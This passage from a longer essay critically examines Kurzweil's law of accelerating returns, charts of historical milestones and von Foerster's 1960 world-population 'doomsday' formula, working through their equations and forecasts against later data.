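
### Where the second exponential comes from

The 2005 book has a mathematical appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. Like Moravec, Kurzweil used V for the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W for the knowledge of how to build computers. He started from a weaker assumption than V = exp(W), namely that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

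V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W = W₀ exp(c₁c₂t). This is ordinary exponential growth and corresponds to the boundary case V = W in Moravec's note. Kurzweil called the assumption conservative because, like Moravec, he thought that inventions usually multiply each other's effects.

To get acceleration, he added the resources that people spend on computing, N, and assumed that they grow exponentially too:

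N = c₃ exp(c₄t) and dW/dt = c₂NV.

The percentage growth rate of W is now c₁c₂c₃ exp(c₄t), which itself grows at the rate c₄. The solution is a double exponential, W = W₀ exp(A exp(c₄t)), where A = c₁c₂c₃/c₄. Kurzweil thus assumes that c₄, the growth rate of spending on computers, is constant.

The 2001 essay had the same idea but a different solution, of the form (Cᵗ)ᵗ, which equals C raised to the power t². Kurzweil called this a double exponential, an error the appendix corrects. The solution's growth rate rises linearly, so it doubles between years 10 and 20 but does not double again until year 40. In a true double exponential, the rate would double again by year 30.

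Sandberg asks why spending (N) should grow independently of knowledge (W). If knowledge makes the economy richer, N should rise with W. Kurzweil's third step describes such a link, since people put more resources into a process as it becomes more effective. If N rises with any positive power of W, the growth rate of W is proportional to a power of W greater than 1, and W has a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil's verbal description therefore implies faster growth than his equations do, unless the link is very weak.

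The appendix also contains a derivation with a link weak enough. Here the growth equation is

dW/dt = W + W ln W.

The percentage growth rate is 1 + ln W, which increases by the same amount each time W doubles. If W starts at 1, the solution is exp(eᵗ − 1), again a double exponential. Kurzweil justified the logarithm by a network effect. He argued that when the internet doubles in size, it becomes more valuable to each user but not twice as valuable. For a network of n users, he took the value to each user as log n and the value of the whole network as n log n. Robert Metcalfe, who invented Ethernet, had proposed n² for the whole network.

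Of these two formulas, only Metcalfe's would give a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil's may well be the better estimate of a network's value to its users, but the equation needs the rate at which people or machines discover new things, which is a different quantity. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil said that an exponent above 1 was difficult to justify on theoretical grounds. His own logarithm has little more theoretical support, and the better argument for it is that a double exponential seemed to match the data.

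### The hardware formula and its forecasts

Kurzweil fitted the following formula to the computers of the twentieth century, with S as the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((Year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

The fraction equals 3.4. In 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11, or −5, so $1,000 bought one calculation every 28 hours. In 2000 the exponent is 20.4 − 11, or 9.4, so $1,000 bought about 2.5 billion calculations per second.

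Speed doubles whenever the exponent rises by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2. In 1900 the exponent rises by 6 × ln(3.4)/100, or 0.073, a year, and this rate grows by a factor of 3.4 every century. The doubling time is therefore 4.1 years in 1900 and 4.1/3.4^((Year − 1900)/100) years in general.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
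| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 0.9 years |
| 2050 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 0.65 years |
| 2100 | 2 × 10⁵⁸ | 0.35 years |

The formula agrees with Kurzweil's description of the past, giving an average doubling time of 2.8 years from 1910 to 1950 and 2.0 years from 1950 to 1966. The researcher Ilkka Tuomi has disputed the history behind it. $1,000 of real hardware also falls well short of the formula's value for 2026.

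The appendix compares the curve with the capacity of one human brain, which Kurzweil estimated at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and of the human race, which he counted as ten billion brains. The next table lists his three forecasts, and its last two columns show when computing would reach the same levels if it had continued to grow from his value for 2000 with a constant doubling time.

| Forecast | Kurzweil's date | Doubling every 1.2 years | Doubling every 2 years |
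|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain for $1,000 | 2023 | 2026 | 2044 |
| One human brain for one cent | 2037 | 2046 | 2077 |
| The whole human race for $1,000 | 2049 | 2066 | 2110 |

Without the acceleration, the first forecast would come only three years later, and the last one 17 years later. Most of the difference between Kurzweil and a more cautious forecaster therefore comes from the doubling time he started with in 2000. The computing power assumed for the brain matters less. Kurzweil estimated that simulating every neuron in detail would take 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times his working figure, but his formula reaches that level in 2031.

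Kurzweil also chose a favourable starting point. In the 2001 essay, the values from 2000 onwards count the simplified operations of a neural network, which he thought were at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary calculations. He estimated that this change was equivalent to about six years of progress.

The formula does not support the claim of 20,000 years of progress. Its growth rate doubles every 57 years, while the claim requires a doubling every ten. Over the twenty-first century, the formula gives 163 doublings of computing power per dollar, compared with 83 at the pace of 2000. That is about 200 years of progress, measured in doublings. Kurzweil remarked that the growth rate in his model was "growing slowly, but nonetheless exponentially". He could answer that paradigm shifts are different from computer prices, but he measured only the prices.

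The fit also casts doubt on Kurzweil's explanation. The model in his appendix makes the growth rate of computing power proportional to spending, N. The fitted growth rate rose 3.4-fold in a century, so under the model spending must have done the same. Kurzweil put spending at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005, which would mean some $300 billion a year in 1905, when computing was done with mechanical calculators. Actual spending must have grown far more than 3.4-fold, so either the growth rate rose much less than proportionally with spending or something else caused the acceleration.

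None of these dates is a mathematical singularity. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) said that the word referred to the event horizon of a black hole, past which it is difficult to see, and not to a point of infinity. He argued that smooth growth can still transform the world once it reaches a certain level. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Growth from 10 million to 80 million looked the same on a chart but changed everyday life. O'Regan made much the same point about thresholds in 1999.

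### Whether the next paradigm arrives in time

Critics of any exponential trend point out that growth uses up its resources, as when rabbits in Australia, Kurzweil's own example, multiply until they run out of food. Kurzweil agreed that this happens within each paradigm. He thought growth could continue from one paradigm to the next because an evolutionary process draws on its own growing stock of methods and on the variety of its surroundings, neither of which runs out. Matter and energy do set a limit, but he expected it to become an issue only in a couple of centuries.

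New paradigms must keep arriving without end and without delay. Suppose each paradigm improves computers a thousandfold in 20 years and then stops. If a successor is always ready, computing power doubles every two years. If there is a ten-year gap before each successor, the average doubling time is three years. For growth to accelerate, each paradigm must also deliver the same improvement in less time than the one before, or a larger improvement in the same time.

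Computing had gone through five paradigms by 2001: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. All four transitions between them succeeded, which gives Kurzweil's law some support, but four is a small sample. The sample is also biased, because we study computing for its continued improvement, and nobody would have proposed such a law for a technology that stalled after its second paradigm.

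In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2001) made this point with an imaginary dinosaur, the "Kurzweilosaurus", which sees animals getting bigger in an arms race and concludes that its descendants will touch the moon. The race stopped, and evolution did not restart it with a new method; other races replaced it. Lanier also complained that Kurzweil merged five technologies into one curve. That objection is weaker, because calculations per second per dollar means the same thing for a relay as for a chip.

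Transport is a more recent case. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the law applies to all of technology. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* objected that the speed record for manned aircraft dates from 1976. One commenter replied that satellites had replaced the spy plane that set the record, and that a faster passenger plane would have no market because the supersonic airliner Concorde had failed commercially. This explains the stall, but it still contradicts the law, which has no exception for technologies that people stop wanting to improve. Progress in computing would stop in the same way in Vinge's 2007 scenario, where bad software ends the demand for faster computers.

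The sixth paradigm is the clearest test, because Kurzweil named it in advance. He wrote in 2001 that Moore's law would end no later than 2019 and that computing would move into three dimensions. He favoured circuits made of carbon nanotubes, and said a cubic inch of them would be a million times as powerful as a brain. A few years later, on the website Edge, he said that people now universally believed in three-dimensional molecular computing and expected it "in plenty of time before Moore's Law runs out". Kurzweil (2007) reported that a circuit based on nanotubes would reach the market the following year.

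Nanotubes have not replaced silicon. The processors that run AI in 2026 are still integrated circuits, although manufacturers stack memory chips in layers and put several chips into one package. Kurzweil's 2001 list also included three-dimensional silicon chips, along with optical, DNA and quantum computing. He can therefore claim partial success, but the list is so long that almost any outcome would count as the sixth paradigm. A stricter test is whether price-performance kept accelerating, because a new paradigm that arrived on time should have sustained the acceleration.

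Kurzweil made a more modest claim in his reply to Kelly, where he wrote that extending a straight line on a semi-logarithmic chart is valid only if you make sure that the necessary paradigms are available and will not saturate. In 1999 the law was supposed to ensure that a new paradigm would replace the old one. If engineers have to check for a new paradigm each time, the forecast depends on their judgement of particular technologies, and the law adds little.

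### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near*. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain in detail by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, would require a massive acceleration of science. Allen and Greaves expected the opposite because of what they called the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons, so understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

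Suppose that as knowledge (W) grows, each calculation yields less new knowledge, in proportion to 1/Wᵇ. If b is 0.5, every doubling of knowledge cuts the yield by 29%. Kurzweil's equation becomes dW/dt = c₂NV/Wᵇ, and over time its solution approaches a plain exponential with a growth rate of c₄/b. The growth rate of knowledge is then twice that of spending if b is 0.5 and ten times that of spending if b is 0.1. Knowledge keeps growing, but for any b above zero its growth is no longer double-exponential. Kurzweil's double exponential therefore requires returns that do not diminish at all, or spending that grows faster than exponentially.

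In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen did not seem to have read the 2005 book. Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and had not addressed the book's arguments about software. In one of these, which Kurzweil had summarized for Kelly, he argued that the genome contains the brain's design and holds only 30 to 100 million bytes once its repetitions are compressed. By this measure, the design is about a billion times simpler than the finished brain.

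Kurzweil's argument that the genome can be compressed into a short recipe is a good reply to anyone who thinks the brain's complexity has no limit. It is a weaker reply to the complexity brake, because a short recipe can produce something that takes very long to understand. Kurzweil himself explained that the genome sets up a process with a lot of randomness, after which the brain organizes itself by interacting with the world.

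His timetable for neuroscience has not held up well. In 2006 he expected people to work out the principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) gives his date for reverse engineering the brain as 2030. As of December 2026, nobody is close to a working model of the whole brain, which favours Allen and Greaves. But the leading AI systems came from the last of their three routes. Engineers built neural networks and trained them on text without first understanding the brain, so slow progress in neuroscience did not hold AI back as much as the essay implied. Kurzweil's argument allowed for this, since he presented reverse engineering as proof that the software could be obtained, not as the only way to obtain it.

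### Has progress sped up at all?

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann rejected the claim that technological progress is accelerating. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he thought that his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s, had experienced more technological progress than he had. She saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80% during her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, had mainly seen the spread of computing.

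Nordmann also objected to using one technology's growth curve to predict another's progress. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain interface, and by 2006 they could send 40. Enthusiasts concluded that such interfaces would be as fast as speech by 2020. But a twentyfold gain every four years would actually have given 1.4 million bits a minute by then, which shows that a trend through two points is a poor basis for a forecast. He doubted the prediction because users had to concentrate hard to send each bit, and faster electronics would not change that.

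One reader replied with a list of dozens of changes since 1957, including satellite navigation, magnetic resonance imaging and mobile phones, and suggested that people forget improvements once they are used to them. The disagreement is partly about what to measure, since computers can improve a millionfold while medicine progresses slowly. Nordmann counted effects on people's lives, whereas Kurzweil's best data are on what machines can do per dollar.

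Kurzweil also made forecasts outside computing, and one of them lets us test the law on the kind of case Nordmann discusses. In an essay written when he was 53, in about 2001, he observed that life expectancy had risen by a few days a year in the eighteenth century, a few weeks a year in the nineteenth, and more than a hundred days a year by the time he wrote. He expected it to be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. The gains came nowhere near that rate. Kurzweil had applied the law by extending an accelerating trend, but medicine did not follow it.

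In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess granted that progress is accelerating and asked where that leads. He started from the claim that the twentieth century's progress would have taken only 20 years at the pace of 2000. He took Kurzweil to mean that the same amount of progress would next take 14 years, then seven, and so on. After fifteen such periods, or about 27 years, all the change of the twentieth century would fit into eight hours, which Bess considered absurd.

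Bess's extrapolation that the intervals keep halving turns Kurzweil's law into a finite-time singularity like Yudkowsky's, because intervals of 14, 7, 3.5 years and so on add up to 28 years. If the rate of progress instead doubles smoothly every decade, the first few centuries' worth of progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These intervals shrink more and more slowly, and their sum has no limit. A century's worth of progress in eight hours then arrives in about 2144 instead of the late 2020s. That prediction is still odd, but 2144 falls in the period when Kurzweil expected physical limits to matter.

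Bess's other example, a nuclear chain reaction, is harder to answer. Each splitting atom sets off two more, until the uranium is used up or blows itself apart. A few kilograms of uranium contain about 10²⁵ atoms, and doubling from a single one uses them all up in about 83 rounds. Kurzweil's formula requires 163 doublings of computing power per dollar in this century alone. Part of a chapter in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) addresses the objection that exponential trends don't last forever, under headings that include "A Virtually Unlimited Limit". The limit may indeed be very high, but so many doublings amount to a very large increase.

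Kurzweil's next book on the subject, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, came out in 2024, two years later than he had planned. In it, he still predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

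## Charts of historical milestones

Kurzweil's claim that the rate of progress doubles every decade came from a chart of great events, such as the first cells, stone tools, writing, printing and the computer. The chart uses logarithmic axes to show how long ago each event happened and how many years passed before the next one. The points lie close to a straight line that runs from billions of years down to decades, and Kurzweil took this as evidence that change has been accelerating since before humans existed.

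| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years until the next milestone | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| First multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million | 57% |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 75% |
| Earliest burials | 105,700 | 69,900 | 66% |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
| Renaissance and printing | 539 | 314 | 58% |
| Modern physics, radio, cars | 100 | 50 | 50% |
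| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 90% |

The gap shrinks more than ten-million-fold from the top row to the bottom, but it is always between half and nine tenths of the event's age. If that fraction were exactly constant, an event ten times as old would have a gap ten times as long, and the line would be straight.

### One list made from thirteen

The dates in the table come from *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), in which the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis combined thirteen lists of milestones. His sources included the American Museum of Natural History, the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer and the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year. Modis compiled the thirteenth list himself, partly because the others covered so little of the twentieth century.

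Together the lists contained 302 dates. Modis sorted them into time buckets that got longer towards the past, and chose the lengths so that each bucket held one cluster of dates. The peak of each cluster became one of 28 "canonical" milestones, from the big bang to the internet. This step already favours a straight line, because with one milestone per bucket, the gaps between milestones also get longer towards the past.

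Modis wanted to measure how much complexity each milestone added. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the gap before the next milestone, and assumed that all 28 were about equally important. The change is then proportional to one divided by the gap. The industrial revolution, with a gap of 125 years, scores 0.008, and modern physics, with a gap of 50 years, scores 0.02. Because the scores are calculated only from the dates, they add no information about complexity.

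### Opposite conclusions from the same dates

Modis numbered the milestones and fitted two curves to their scores. On the exponential curve, each milestone brings 2.13 times as much change as the one before, so each gap is 47% as long as the last. The next gaps would be 13.4 years, 6.3 years, 3 years, 1.4 years and so on, which add up to about 25 years. The curve is exponential when plotted against the milestone number, but in calendar time it has a finite-time singularity, for the same reason as Yudkowsky's sum of doublings.

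On the other curve, the total change follows a logistic curve, so the change per milestone rises to a peak and then falls. The next gaps between milestones would be 38, 45, 69 and 124 years. Modis preferred this curve and placed the peak in about 1990. He thought that complexity produces more complexity, but a system with too many connections loses its ability to adapt, so growth must slow. He also found it absurd that people alive in 2026 might have witnessed all the change that can ever happen.

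The logistic curve fitted better, with a confidence level of 70% compared with 30% for the exponential. Each figure is roughly the chance of a misfit at least as large as the observed one if that curve were correct, not the odds that the curve is correct. Both curves pass by the usual standards. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* therefore says that Modis's data can be read as either the first half of a logistic curve or a sequence that ends in a singularity.

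Kurzweil used the same material in his 2005 book and saw no peak. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) disputed Kurzweil's claim to have fifteen independent sources. One was the average of thirteen others, one was Modis's own list, and Boyer had supplied his list without dates, so Modis added them.

When Kelly criticized a chart of this kind, Kurzweil replied that its line cannot be extended into the future, because the time axis is logarithmic, and that the chart was meant only to show that paradigm shifts had accelerated. This limit is reasonable, but it also rules out using the chart as evidence for a steady ten-year doubling. On the straight line, the rate of change doubles each time the distance from the present halves, so the doubling that began 200 years ago took a century and the one that began 20 years ago took a decade.

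Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a hyperbola to Modis's dates, in which the number of milestones per year is 2.054/(2029 − t), where t is the calendar year. The formula gives about one milestone per century around 1829 and one per thousand years around the year 29. The rate becomes infinite in 2029. Korotayev pointed out that Kurzweil had mistaken this pattern for an exponential.

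The very close fit is weak evidence for the singularity's date. Moving that date by 29 years changes the time from the invention of the wheel to the singularity by only 0.6%, so the date depends almost entirely on the last four gaps. With the same constant, each of these gaps gives a different date: 2106 for the gap after the Renaissance, 2032 for the industrial revolution, 2003 for modern physics and 2042 for the transistor.

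### Why early data fit an S-curve and an exponential

Suppose someone measures a quantity three times, ten years apart, and gets 1, 2 and about 4. The equation dX/dt = aX + bX² can describe a logistic curve if b is negative, an exponential if b is zero, or a curve with a finite-time singularity if b is positive. The table shows which of these curves passes through all three points.

| Third reading | Curve through the three points | Value in year 50 |
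|---|---|---|
| 3.90 | Logistic with a ceiling of 40 | 19 |
| 3.96 | Logistic with a ceiling of 100 | 25 |
| 4.00 | Exponential | 32 |
| 4.10 | Infinite in year 55.5 | 90 |

A 5% difference in one reading separates a ceiling of 40 from an infinite value. Later readings would distinguish the two, but only once growth is well on its way to the ceiling. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, calculated that when a logistic curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15% above the logistic curve.

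Historical milestones are imprecise data. Modis's exponential curve predicts a gap of 29 years after the 1950 milestone, which includes DNA and the transistor. The gap in his data is 45 years, because he chose the internet as the next milestone and dated it to 1995. If he had chosen the personal computer, which reached a mass market in the late 1970s, the curve would have passed almost exactly through the last point.

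Modis also tried to estimate the ceiling on growth from the "knee", the point where growth starts to look explosive. In his 2006 examples, which were world population, American oil production and the number of transistors per chip, the knee fell between 3% and 28% of the ceiling. He concluded that Kurzweil's trends had less than a hundredfold growth left after the knee. But Modis agreed that an exponential has no knee, and his estimate for population was 28% if he placed the knee in 1950 and 8% if he placed it three centuries earlier.

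Fitting S-curves sometimes works. Modis fitted one to American AIDS deaths up to 1988 and forecast that they would level off at 2.3% of all deaths. The data followed the curve until about 1995. His internet forecasts were less accurate. He expected use to level off at 72% of Americans, and to reach only 33% of people outside the United States and the European Union within ten years, before a possible new wave of growth. By the early 2020s, more than 90% of Americans and more than half of the people outside both regions were online.

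### The forecasts and the years since

The exponential fit predicted milestones in about 2009, 2015 and 2018, then one every six days by 2022, and infinitely many within another year. In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* twenty years later, Modis reported that none of the first three had appeared. Smartphones or social media could arguably count, but nobody could find a milestone for every week of 2022, so the exponential fit was wrong.

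The logistic fit predicted the next milestone in about 2033, 38 years after the internet. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, decided that the milestone had already arrived in the form of AI. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, dated it to 2023, which is 28 years after the internet. That gap is closer to the logistic forecast of 38 years than to the exponential forecast of 13. But it is much shorter than the previous gap, so by Modis's measure change was still accelerating.

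Modis now uses a list of 14 milestones beginning with the domestication of fire, and the peak has moved from about 1990 to around the present. He expects the next milestone in about 2050, perhaps a cluster including bioengineering and quantum computing, and thinks it will bring less change than AI. Under his definition, nobody can calculate how much change AI brings until the next milestone arrives. Kelly's complaint about the singularity could also apply to a peak that stays close to the present as the years pass.

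A different problem with Korotayev's hyperbola is that it can't be checked against the years since 1995 without a rule for what counts as a milestone. Extended from the internet in 1995, the hyperbola gives further milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. An enthusiast could match each of these dates to a separate advance in AI, whereas Modis counts all of AI as one milestone.

### A straight line without acceleration

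In a world where exactly one important event happens every year, a historian can't list them all, and she remembers recent events in more detail than old ones. She therefore keeps one event from 10 years ago, one from 20, one from 40 and so on, doubling the age each time.

| Age of the listed event | Gap to the next listed event | Important events left out |
|---|---|---|
| 5,120 years | 2,560 years | 2,559 |
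| 640 years | 320 years | 319 |
| 80 years | 40 years | 39 |
| 20 years | 10 years | 9 |

Every gap is half the event's age, so the points form a straight line on the logarithmic chart, even though nothing in this world accelerates. The historian's rule closely resembles Korotayev's equation, in which each gap is the time remaining until 2029 divided by 2.054. The main difference is that her gaps shrink to zero at the moment of writing. If she had lived a thousand years earlier and followed the same rule, she would have drawn the same chart and found history converging on her own time.

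The way the chart measures time adds to the effect. The gap between an event and the next one listed cannot be longer than the first event's age, because the next event must already have happened. An event from 50 years ago can have a gap of at most 50 years, however rarely milestones occur.

*New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, lists historical milestones that appear to converge on 2040 and explains why readers should distrust the list. Schmidhuber took a human lifetime as 80 years and placed great developments at 512, 256, 128 lifetimes and so on before 2040. They range from the spread of modern humans out of Africa, through farming and writing, to the personal computer and the web. Each date has an error of up to about 10%. Schmidhuber warned that he might have noticed the patterns that suited him, because he was born in 1963 and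 very much wanted to see the convergence.

Schmidhuber then imagined a historian in 1525. Printing had reached the West in about 1444, Europeans rediscovered America 48 years later, and the Reformation began 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 96 years, and the milestones would converge in 1540. He suggested that people and societies may give equal memory to periods that double in length the further back they go. This might explain why prophets in every age have thought the end was near.

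Kelly made a similar point on The Technium. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended Kurzweil's line to the present day, which made the singularity seem to be happening already. Kelly argued that someone like Benjamin Franklin, drawing the same chart in 1800, would have found a singularity in 1800. The argument works well against milestone charts because they count years back from whenever the author draws them.

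Modis himself conceded in an afterthought to his 2012 chapter that fading memory alone would be enough to explain the pattern of his milestones. Someone had told him that Facebook was as important as the internet and belonged on his list. Modis wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone would remember Facebook in a thousand years.

People can also select events to fit a curve. Lanier showed how easy this is with a series that runs from the American Revolution and the Civil War to women's suffrage, civil rights, women's liberation and gay rights. The events get closer together as they approach a moral singularity in about 1969. Sandberg describes a study that fitted a formula to only five historical "mindsteps" and found that they converge on 2053. He adds that people who already believe in a particular kind of singularity are more likely to look for a model that produces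 one.

### Whether independent lists answer the objection

The usual reply is that many people have made such lists and found the same pattern. In the best example, which Korotayev gives, Alexander Panov in Moscow and Modis in Geneva compiled their lists at about the same time, from different sources and without knowing of each other, and both lists show a similar hyperbolic acceleration. This makes it unlikely that the pattern comes from one person's odd choices.

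The independence of the lists does not answer the memory objection, because the people who compiled them can still share a bias. Schmidhuber noted that Kurzweil's historians were all contemporaries. They look back from the same date, rely on the same surviving records and fossils, and know far more about the last five centuries than about any earlier five. If the objection is correct, their lists should therefore agree.

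Most of the lists that Modis combined also covered only part of the past. Astronomers supplied the early dates, palaeontologists the middle ones and historians the latest. As the dates approach the present, the subject narrows from the universe to the Earth, then to apes, and finally to human civilization. A list that switches to a narrower subject can include smaller events, which happen more often. This undermines the assumption that all milestones are equally important.

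Sagan's calendar shows how strongly a list's format can affect the gaps between events. Between 4,800 and 500 years ago, its events are always 400 or 500 years apart, with no acceleration. Modis noticed the reason. One second of the calendar represents nearly 500 years, and Sagan seems to have filled in one entry per second. A textbook that gives recent periods more pages can similarly make change appear to accelerate.

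History may still have accelerated. Comparing lists from different centuries would be a better test. If Korotayev's equation is right, milestones were about 110 years apart around 1800, so the most recent gaps in a list written then should level off at about that length. If memory produces the pattern, the gaps in that list should keep shrinking towards zero in 1800, as they do towards the present in modern lists.

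## World population and the infinite value forecast for November 2026

Population can be measured by counting people, whereas milestone charts depend on which events someone chooses to list. In 1960 three researchers fitted a curve to past population counts and calculated that the number of people would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population also comes first on Chislenko's list of trends that futurists watched until the trends peaked. The date has now passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive.

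### A curve through 24 estimates

The physicist Heinz von Foerster worked at the University of Illinois on cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and fitted this formula:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The denominator reaches zero at t = 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. The paper's population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

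The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly a hyperbola. The yearly growth rate equals 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so each doubling takes about half of the remaining time, or 34 years from 1960 and 13 years from 2000. The growth rate is also nearly proportional to population, and around 1960 it rose by about half a percentage point with each extra billion people.

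Earlier forecasters had usually assumed that population had a ceiling. The biologist Raymond Pearl fitted logistic curves and predicted a series of maximum populations, but according to *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, the world passed each of them without pause. Von Foerster and colleagues accepted logistic curves for fruit flies in milk bottles, because the flies compete for limited food. But people can communicate and form coalitions, so von Foerster's group treated humanity as a single player in a game against nature. They let the growth rate rise with population and estimated the strength of this effect from the data.

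The exact day of the forecast was partly a joke. In Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the published margin of error was five and a half years either way. The forecast therefore covered 2021 to 2032.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also reports that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Nobody in Charlemagne's time knew the world's population, but the claim does reflect the fact that a true hyperbola reaches infinity on a fixed date. The milestone charts have no such date.

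Running the formula backwards is less flattering. It gives a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

### What von Foerster wanted

The paper divides people who argued about population into optimists, who expected technology to keep feeding everyone, and pessimists, who expected famine. Von Foerster and colleagues agreed with the optimists about food, since population growth had followed a smooth curve through several technological revolutions. They concluded that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

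They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population at a chosen level as a thermostat holds a temperature. It had to control births, since nobody wanted to shorten lives. In 1960 this meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family. They listed proposals such as heavy taxes on larger families, and regretted that people sent into space could not be given a re-entry permit.

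Readers could not tell how seriously to take this. The historian Alan MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026). He found that von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, never broke character in public. Von Foerster once wrote a withering reply to a letter in *Science*, then had to revise it hurriedly when he learned the letter was a joke. MacEachern also found it unclear whether the authors had birth control or coercion in mind. TIME reported that von Foerster considered heavy taxation comparatively painless and that he was the father of three. But when a pregnant woman in Nova Scotia wrote to him that women had no real choice about having children, he agreed wholeheartedly and promised to use what influence he had.

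Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster and understood it as a tongue-in-cheek way to show that models which assume stability are hopeless, and that humanity should act before the planet's limits took effect. This fits the published text, which makes the forecast conditional on population continuing to grow as it had for two thousand years. Von Foerster and his coauthors believed that population growth was accelerating but did not believe that population would become infinite.

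### Demographers and the record

Demographers project population from birth and death rates in each age group, and many objected to extending a curve through the totals. In 1962 the demographer Harold Dorn suggested that the forecast might prove unreliable in record time, but it held up much longer than that. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists the later exchanges in *Science*, including a 1975 letter on whether doomsday was on target and his own 1987 letter, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

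| Date | Population by the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% |
| 13 November 2026 | Infinite | 8.3 billion | Infinite |

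MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula became less accurate from about 1993, halfway to the predicted doomsday. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the divergence from the formula to the late 1970s. The growth rate had peaked even earlier, according to Ortiz-Ospina (2026) in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. It reached over 2% a year in 1963 and had fallen below 1% by 2020.

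These dates differ because population responds slowly to a change in its growth rate. The formula predicted that growth would pass 2% a year in 1977, but it did so more than a decade earlier. Population therefore got ahead of the formula's prediction and stayed ahead until the mid-1990s. By then the formula predicted growth of 3% a year, about twice the actual rate. Its apparent success in the early 1990s was largely a coincidence.

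The demographers' method did better over the longer period. In 1958 the United Nations projected about 6.3 billion people for 2000, which was much closer to the actual population than the formula's 6.9 billion.

Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives a population of 8.30 billion on 1 July 2026 and a growth rate of 0.83% for the year, based on the 2024 edition of World Population Prospects, the United Nations' official estimates and projections. These figures imply a population of 8.33 billion on 13 November, which the formula gives for 2004. For a population of that size, the formula gives growth of about 4.5% a year. According to IISD, the United Nations now expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly.

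Refitting the curve to later data only postpones the problem. *Hominid evolution* (2010) uses a hyperbola that becomes infinite in about 2040. The hyperbola gives the right population for 2000, but about 18 billion for November 2026.

### Why more people might mean faster growth

The mathematician Sarah Hart explains in *News just in* (2026) that people have an advantage over bacteria in a dish because they can think. More people have more ideas, and better ideas make it possible to feed more people. The economist Michael Kremer modeled this feedback in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

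1. Food output is A × p^α, where A is the level of technology and p is population. Because the amount of land is fixed, α is below 1, and doubling the number of farmers less than doubles the harvest.
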